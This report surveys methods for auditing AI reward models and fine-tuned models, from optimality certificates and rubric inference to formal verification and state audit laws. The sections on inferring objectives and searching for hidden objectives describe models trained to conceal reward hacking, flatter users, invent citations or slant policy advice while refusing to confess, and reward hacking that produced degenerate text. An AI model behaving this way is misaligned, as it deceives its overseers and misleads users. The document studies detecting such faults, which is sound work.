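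Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, and the other scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36. The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words about violence in the first model and to fragments of computer code in the second. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, and "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the second model. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples. If so, a reward model could learn this bias by fitting its data well, and a certificate for its training loss would not reveal it.

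They also compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread". On average, two reward models agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs, while a reward model and the visitors agreed on about 65%. "Black people" ranked around 203rd of some 7,500 items for the visitors and 6,591st on average for the models. The visitors do not represent the public. Still, a high benchmark rank does not rule out such gaps, since nine of the ten models were among the top twenty on a standard benchmark.

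The certificate covers only single tokens. The larger vocabulary allows about $1.7\times10^{16}$ three-token replies, too many to score, so Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the model that preferred "LOVE", it found a three-token string containing "LIFE" and some formatting marks that scored 9.45, more than twice the certified single-token maximum. The best reply overall therefore scores at least 9.45, but nobody knows the maximum. Many of the longer strings it found were ungrammatical, and a model fine-tuned with a KL penalty might never produce them.

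### Turning a reward model into a rubric

Sodhi and colleagues try to describe in words what a reward model favours in ordinary answers. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. A second language model uses a rubric to compare pairs of responses, and the rubric writer gets more reward the closer these judgments are to the reward model's.

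ARGO was applied to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for the first model put relevance and concrete output above accuracy, and it listed a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The rubric for the second favoured direct answers and short refusals, and it penalized invented details. The two groups judged different prompts and responses, which may explain part of the difference.

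A third reward model, trained on judgments of how web pages look, rated a page with a stronger layout higher even though some of its buttons were broken. Findings like these suggest fixes, such as adding a separate reward for working buttons.

For the ordinary users, the rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Rubrics trained directly on the users' own choices reached about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. Even the better rubrics leave about a quarter of the reward model's preferences unexplained, and a rubric with perfect accuracy on ordinary pairs could still miss a rare exploit like the emoji answer. Sodhi and colleagues have not tested whether training on an edited rubric would remove an unwanted preference from the resulting policy.

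### Measuring which features earn reward

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measures preferences for features chosen in advance. The study used 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and an open reward model with 435 million parameters. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were possible distractions. A regression then estimated each feature's *imprint*, the number of points it adds to the score when the prompt and the other features stay the same.

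Revel and colleagues measured the effect of training on this dataset by comparing the model with an earlier version that had not seen it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where scores ran from about −8 to 6. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the model in the intended direction, but the model still rewarded good style.

After training, the reward model still preferred the response that people had rejected in 26% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier version had agreed with people and the trained one did not. Revel and colleagues call the 26% *alignment resistance*, but the data may explain some of it. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Where it had a preference, it agreed with people on only 34% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got wrong, compared with 86%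 of those that both got right.

Even a perfect reward model would disagree with 30% of individual judgments if judges split seven to three on every pair. An optimality certificate could help show whether the data or the training is at fault, but for a deep model like this one, it would probably cover only the linear head.

The last part of SEAL tests whether style alone can change the reward model's choice. A language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone, with the rewrites intended to preserve their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13% when the preferred response became less positive, and by a similar amount when the rejected one became more positive. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found a similar weakness in other reward models, which were much more sensitive to changes in response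 style than to noise in the prompt.

All of this depends on the list of features. If nobody includes cat emojis, the regression cannot show that the model favors them. ARGO can find preferences that nobody listed, but only those that affect many pairs. The token search can find a rare extreme but doesn't measure how much it matters in ordinary use.

### Do labelled scores match their labels?

Some reward models produce separate scores with labels such as helpfulness or verbosity. ArmoRM, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 19 linear heads on shared features and a gate that weights them differently for each prompt. According to *reward-lens* (2026), because of the gate, no single direction in the features describes the final reward, so inspecting an average of the heads gives only an approximation. The final reward of *Multi-Head ProbeRM* is easier to audit because it is the average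 of five scores, so each score contributes a fifth of its value.

A certificate that the "helpfulness" head fits its training ratings almost as well as possible would not prove that the head measures helpfulness. To test whether it does, the auditor needs pairs of responses that differ in helpfulness and little else.

An informal 2026 test of ArmoRM built such pairs from human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The two responses in each pair differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and by at most 1 point on four others. The verbosity head scored the wordier response higher in 95% of 200 pairs, and the complexity head scored the more complex one higher in 86% of 35 pairs. The helpfulness head scored the more helpful response higher in only 67% of 200 pairs.

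On 800 ordinary comparisons, the verbosity head agreed with people's choices 39% of the time. This is not evidence against its label, because people often prefer the shorter answer. The helpfulness head agreed 43% of the time on the same data, which is more worrying, although some people were choosing the less harmful response instead of the more helpful one. An auditor who used only ordinary comparisons could therefore reject a head that works well.

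### Inferring an objective from behaviour

A fine-tuned model contains no reward model to inspect, but an auditor can look for a reward that would explain its behaviour. One always exists, because every policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. The auditor therefore needs to check whether a simple reward explains the behaviour, and whether other simple rewards explain it equally well.

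*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the model before fine-tuning. It treats the fine-tuned model's response as preferred and fits a linear reward on frozen features with the Bradley–Terry rule. This is the same problem as training a linear reward head, but the paper estimates a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best set. A wide distribution means many different objectives could explain the behaviour.

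If every weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the most probable weights minimize the loss $F$ from the convex case with $\lambda=1/(N\sigma_0^2)$, so the gradient bound applies to them and provides a certificate.

Bou and colleagues tested the method on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to avoid toxic text. They used a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true objective. The inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic text by 1.3 standard deviations for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and by 1.8 for one with 8 billion. In a similar experiment on helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked the preferred response higher about 73% of the time for both sizes.

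They also used the inferred reward to fine-tune the original model again. The data came in five rounds, each updating the distribution from the one before. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, with repetitive text and unfinished sentences. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true classifier did. This is strong evidence that the inferred reward captured something useful, but auditors examining a company's model would not have the true classifier for comparison.

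The distribution became narrower with each round, which Bou and colleagues interpret as falling ambiguity. However, their approximation treats the weights as independent, which can make the ambiguity look smaller than it is. In the earlier example, every preferred response is both correct and confident, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the data narrow the sum to a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the weights should keep its original standard deviation of 1.41, because the comparisons provide no information about it. The usual normal approximation with independent weights would give 0.14, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the data had determined how heavily the model weights correctness relative to confidence.

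To settle that question, the auditor needs prompts on which the two features conflict, such as a choice between a hesitant correct answer and a confident wrong one. The method also flags unfamiliar inputs, since its uncertainty rose with their distance from the training data (a correlation of 0.99). A linear model produces much of this effect automatically, because the variance of its score grows with the size of the features.

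### Searching for a hidden objective

A company, or someone who tampered with its data, might have trained a model to hide what it does. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

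People cannot repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered users, some invented citations, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training taught the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

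| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's internal values to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools gave no benefit without the helper model, so the improvement came mainly from trying more varied prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some models but did worse than the best prompting tools. The honesty tool often made models claim faults they did not have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

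Success also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which learned from documents describing the behaviour. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

A correctly identified fault is a witness, since anyone can repeat the prompt and look at the response. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the model has no fault. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and the search finds such faults 22% of the time with no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 44%. If the search could find such faults 58% of the time, the chance would fall to 30%.

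The rates in a real audit may be higher or lower than these. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the strongest current models would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that faults from narrow training may be easier to detect than those that emerge gradually during ordinary training.

### Proving a property of the network

If an auditor can define a fault precisely, a proof can sometimes rule it out completely. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a reward head ever gives a higher score just because a response is longer. A small head has two inputs between 0 and 1, correctness $c$ and length $\ell$, and one ReLU unit:

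$$r(c,\ell)=2c-\ell+(\ell-c)_+$$

The term $-\ell$ penalizes length, but the ReLU unit can give some of the penalty back. To test the property, compare two responses with the same correctness and lengths $\ell\le\ell'$. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the outputs of the ReLU unit for the shorter and longer response. The longer one scores higher only if $h'-h>\ell'-\ell$. There are two cases:

- If the unit is off for the longer response, then $h'=0$. Since $h$ is never negative, $h'-h\le0\le\ell'-\ell$.
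- If the unit is on, then $h'=\ell'-c$. Since $h$ is at least $\ell-c$, $h'-h\le\ell'-\ell$.

Neither case allows a higher score, so the property holds for every possible input. If the ReLU unit counted 1.5 times as much, a response with $c=0$ would gain 0.5 points when its length rose from 0 to 1, and this one example would prove the property false.

Verification programs use the same reasoning on larger networks. To disprove a property, they need only one counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). To prove a property, they build a tree of cases, much like the certificate for an integer program. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one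 list grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and numbers involved. But the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025), so a complete proof can be very large.

In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) present a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format, which a separate program can check in exact arithmetic. They tested it on networks with 64 to 1,024 neurons. The results in the table are for runs that used 16 processor cores to find proofs and one to check them. Each question had a time limit of 30 or 90 minutes, and the answers include counterexamples as well as proofs.

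| Benchmark | Neurons | Questions answered | Average time to prove | Average time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERSYVE | 64–198 | 20 of 20 | 158 s | 71 s |
| SAFENLP (text) | 128 | 895 of 1,080 | 124 s | 244 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 | 155 of 180 | 618 s | 1,014 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 512–1,024 | 269 of 540 | 520 s | 263 s |

Over 99% of the proofs were valid. PICID once declared a false property true, but its proof had a marked gap at the steps where the error could have occurred. Neither these proofs nor SCIP's certificates cover the simplification of the problem before the search begins.

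Faster verifiers can handle more questions, but their proofs are less detailed. One of them, NeuralSAT, answered all 180 aircraft questions. Its checker used floating-point instead of exact arithmetic and confirmed only 58 proofs, compared with 98 for PICID.

Isac and colleagues did not test whether a score can rise with a single feature. That question requires comparing two runs of the same network, and the prover they mention for such comparisons handles only a few neurons. But an auditor can join two copies of a reward head into one network that outputs the difference between their scores. PICID can then be used as usual, though on twice as many neurons. It could currently handle a head with about 500 ReLU units. A whole reward model with billions of parameters is far too large, and PICID supports only ReLU networks, which excludes standard language models.

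The auditor must also be able to change the feature separately. Length was a separate input in the example, but in a real reward model, adding a sentence changes thousands of features at once. A proof that varies only one of them shows little about the effect of a longer response. The auditor would have to describe every combination of features that padding can produce, and the proof would cover only the combinations described. The company's commitment to the weights would also have to show that the proof concerns the head in use.

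A linear head requires no case analysis, because the sign of a weight shows whether the score rises or falls with that feature. The head certified as near-optimal in the convex case had a weight of 0.74 on length, so its score always rises with length. The developer could forbid this by requiring that weight to be zero or negative. With correctness as a second feature, the lowest possible loss would rise only from 0.297 to 0.312. The training problem would still be convex, so besides checking the sign of the weight, the auditor could certify that the head is near-optimal among heads that meet the requirement.

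## Putting a certificate into an audit file and judging it

A reviewer may open an audit file years after the people who assembled it have left. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, requires a large AI developer to keep the full report of each safety audit for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterward. A gradient and a loss value are useless to the reviewer unless the file also specifies the exact optimization problem they were computed for.

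### A record for a linear reward head

Yeganegi and colleagues say a minimum record should contain the problem, the checks that were run, any better models found, the coverage, evidence about the real task, and the resources used. The sample record below adapts their list to a reward model with a linear head, trained on the penalized loss from the convex case. The numbers are fictional.

| Field | Sample entry |
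|---|---|
| Claim | The head's loss is within 0.000013 of the lowest possible for this problem |
| Objective | Average Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.005 times the sum of squared weights, in words and in code |
| Data | 30,000 comparisons, with their Merkle root and a list of exclusions |
| Model class | All linear heads on 2,048 features from one frozen language model, with that model's hash |
| Weights | Hash of the submitted head, and of the head in use on the audit date |
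| Precision | Features in BF16, head in 32-bit, check in 64-bit, with 0.000001 added to the gradient for rounding |
| Attained value | 0.531200, rounded up |
| Lower bound | 0.531187, rounded down, from a gradient of at most 0.0005 and λ = 0.01 |
| Coverage | All 30,000 comparisons; the auditor recomputed the features of all 60,000 responses |
| Checker | Version and hash; a second checker by another programmer agrees |
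| Replay | Where the data, weights and code are, and who can open them |
| Lapses when | The head, the features or the data change |
| Claims not made | That these features are the best available, that the scores match people's judgments of new responses, or that a policy trained on them behaves well |

The same gradient implies that the weights are within 0.05 of the optimal ones. If no response's feature list has a length (the square root of its sum of squares) above 5, every score is within 0.25 points of the optimal head's score. That may be too loose for someone choosing between candidates with close scores. The company could then train the head a little longer, since a gradient ten times smaller would bring the scores within 0.025 points of the optimal head's.

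The coverage entry is easy to get wrong. This certificate requires recomputing all 60,000 feature lists, which is most of the work, so an auditor might recompute a random 1,000 and trust the rest. That spot check can expose carelessness, but it isn't enough for this certificate. Even if all 1,000 match, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of the lists, or about 180, are wrong. Errors in 180 lists could shift the gradient by as much as 0.06, which would raise the bound on the gap to about 0.18. That is about a third of the loss and more than 10,000 times the gap claimed in the record.

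Yeganegi and colleagues point out that a hash can authenticate a model but can't be used to recreate it. The file therefore needs the weights and data themselves, or instructions that regenerate them exactly. They also ask for two compute figures, one for the check alone and one for redoing everything from scratch. Refitting a head takes very little compute, but only because the language model underneath is already trained.

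*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), a paper on auditing AI that runs on personal devices, proposes separate fields for the strength of the evidence, the outcome of the test and the status of the claim. These fields would also suit optimality certificates. The evidence in the sample record is very strong because it is a proof, but the claim it supports is narrow, and a single overall grade would hide that difference.

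### Six failures and how to find them

| Failure | How it shows | Question for the reviewer to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate covers the wrong objective | A second program, written from the description in words, gives different losses or rewards on the same examples | Did anyone outside the training team turn the description into code? |
| The checkpoint is stale | The hash in the record differs from that of the model in use | Which model are users getting today? |
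| The samples miss rare responses | Someone finds a response that alone proves a higher value than the stated upper limit | Who searched for high-scoring responses on purpose, and how hard? |
| The test suite is weak | Deliberately damaged copies of the model pass | How bad could a model be and still pass? |
| Rounding errors affect the bound | The gap changes noticeably when the checker uses more digits | Does the bound include a proven limit on rounding error? |
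| Nobody can replay the certificate | The file has hashes but no weights, or a second run gives a different result | Has an outsider rerun the check from the file alone? |

A certificate computed for the wrong objective or from a stale checkpoint still passes the checker, and nothing in it looks unusual. To find the error, the reviewer has to compare the certificate with something else, such as a second implementation or the model in use.

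A valid certificate stays true of the weights it covers, but companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions end. This is easy to do for a certificate, because a program can compare the hashes of the certified and deployed weights every day.

Yeganegi and colleagues' image experiments include an example of a weak suite. After repairs, all three of their networks with one-bit weights passed the core suite, but two then failed a fuller suite, which also included a challenge that reset a block of layers and retrained it without intermediate targets. An audit file that recorded only "passed" would not have shown these failures.

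An auditor can measure a suite's strength by damaging copies of a good model, for example by stopping their training early, and counting how many the suite catches. If it catches all 60 in a random sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such copies. The suite may still miss other kinds of faults. The auditor should also fix the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results. Yeganegi and colleagues recommend setting this tolerance above the numerical uncertainty by whatever margin matters for the intended use.

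### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. The laws share much of their wording, and their main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above 500 million dollars and train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as a disclosure law. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models the company uses internally. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

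The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Senate's amending bill (2026) has nearly the same ten topics but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. California and New York can both fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026), and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

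Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the law firm Latham & Watkins calls its law the first in the US to do so. From January 1, 2028, these companies must hire an auditor who has no financial stake in them and whose fee doesn't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, though the company may require on-site review and restrict note-taking. The auditor's signed report covers whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, where it deviated, and how well its internal controls work.

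None of these provisions calls for evidence about the training objective, the reward model or how well training optimized it. The California and New York texts mention objectives, but in the definition of an AI model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in its summary of all three laws.

A certificate could still enter an Illinois audit indirectly. Companies must follow their own frameworks, so if a framework promised certified reward heads, the auditor would have to check whether the company had produced them. New York's law allows the responsible office to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might be able to use this provision to ask for evidence about objectives without a new law.

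It is less clear who will do the audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Research on AI audits is also at an early stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and that more than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be.

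### Which assurance level a certificate needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ in how long the audit lasts, what the auditor can see and how much it costs. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. The last column below, which is not part of their proposal, matches the access at each level to the certificates and tests in earlier sections.

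| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost (dollars) | Certificates and tests it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks | Model outputs and some internal documents | 300,000–600,000 | None that need weights or training data |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Also output probabilities, samples of logs and staff interviews | 1 million or more | Comparing the adjusted rewards of two responses |
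| AAL-3 (high) | Years | Also all model weights, detailed logs and "proof of training" | Several million a year | Certified linear heads, challengers, process proofs |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Also inspection of training data and hardware, with unannounced visits | Several million a year | The same, with less reliance on the company's records |

For the adjusted-reward test at AAL-2, the auditor mainly needs output probabilities, but the company would also have to provide the reference policy and the reward scores. Certifying a linear head is simple, but it requires the kind of access typical of AAL-3 unless the company makes a special arrangement or uses a zero-knowledge proof.

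In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if major investment began soon. At AAL-2, auditors still assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so a certificate at that level can combine a rigorous proof with data the auditor has accepted on trust.

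*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit on the auditor's independence, on whether an AI auditor shares its underlying model with the system under audit, and on the quality of the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit. An audit based on a flawless certificate would therefore get a low grade if only the company's own staff had checked the certificate. That grade is harsh for the arithmetic, which anyone with the files can repeat, but fair for the problem statement, which the same staff may have chosen to suit themselves.

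The rule about shared models also applies to the second implementation of the reward. If one AI model wrote both the training code and the program meant to check it, both could contain the same misreading of the objective. The protocol allows AI systems to gather evidence, but the audit opinion must come from a named person with the authority to withhold it.

### Cost and secrecy

For a linear head, the certificate adds almost nothing to the cost of an audit. Agreeing on the exact problem will probably take more staff time than any of the computing. Other models need much more computing. A search for better versions of a deep network can take as long as training did, and an upper limit for a fine-tuned policy can require billions of samples.

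Companies have good reasons to keep the underlying files secret. Preference data may contain users' conversations, and anyone with the reward model could use it to find responses it overrates. On-site review protects the files but makes replay harder, because the auditor may leave without a copy. The company then has to store everything, and the auditor should keep the hashes to confirm later that the stored files haven't changed.

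A zero-knowledge proof avoids showing the files, but it requires more entries in the audit file. Some proof systems depend on public data that a trusted party must generate first, so the audit file should name that party. In 2025, Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for these proofs, so a reviewer in ten years may need the original checking software. The audit file should include that software too.

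Companies will want to redact the public version. In the sample record, the objective, model class, gap, coverage and list of claims not made reveal little about the data, so the public version should include all of them.

### When readers mistake a certificate for a safety guarantee

PYMNTS has already misread the Illinois law this way. Its article *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) said the law forces the largest AI companies to "prove their systems are safe" before releasing them. The law's audit tests whether a company complied with rules about frameworks and transparency, so a company could pass it with a model that later causes harm.

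An optimality certificate is even easier to misread, because people hear "optimal" as praise and take a proof to be final. A company could truthfully announce that outside experts had mathematically certified its reward model as optimal, even if the model rewards padding. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that presented such a certificate as proof of safety might be breaking the law.

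It helps to state a conclusion's limits in the conclusion itself. Brundage and colleagues do this in their sample conclusions, which include limits such as the length of the evaluation and the kind of access. A similar conclusion for the sample record would be: "On these 30,000 comparisons, no linear head using these features has a loss more than 0.000013 below this head's. We did not test whether the responses this head scores highly are good." The second sentence should appear wherever the first one does, including in press releases.

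The reviewer can also ask the company's staff to explain the certificate. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), none of the audit proposals it surveyed would test whether the people involved understand their systems. Someone who can't explain which models the certificate excludes, or why the penalty is 0.01, probably doesn't understand it well enough to rely on it.

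### Who should produce one today

Teams that train linear reward heads on frozen features should produce a certificate routinely, even if no auditor asks for one. It takes seconds, exposes unfinished training, and lets them rule out poor optimization of the head when the reward model performs poorly. Researchers who publish such models could include the record so that others can check the fit without retraining. Developers of content filters that choose from a few fixed answers should also produce certificates routinely, because they can calculate the optimality gap for each input almost exactly.

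A company with a deep reward model and a general-purpose chatbot cannot currently produce a full certificate. Its engineers can still train challengers and compare adjusted rewards, and any better model they find is useful even if no auditor sees it. In the audit file, they should label these results as witnesses or passed tests, since neither proves that the model is close to optimal.

An auditor preparing for the first Illinois audits has no legal reason to ask for a certificate. An auditor with a limited budget would do better to recompute a sample of the rewards from a plain description of the objective and test the model's conduct directly. An auditor who already has access to a linear head and its data should also run the optimality check, because it adds little work.
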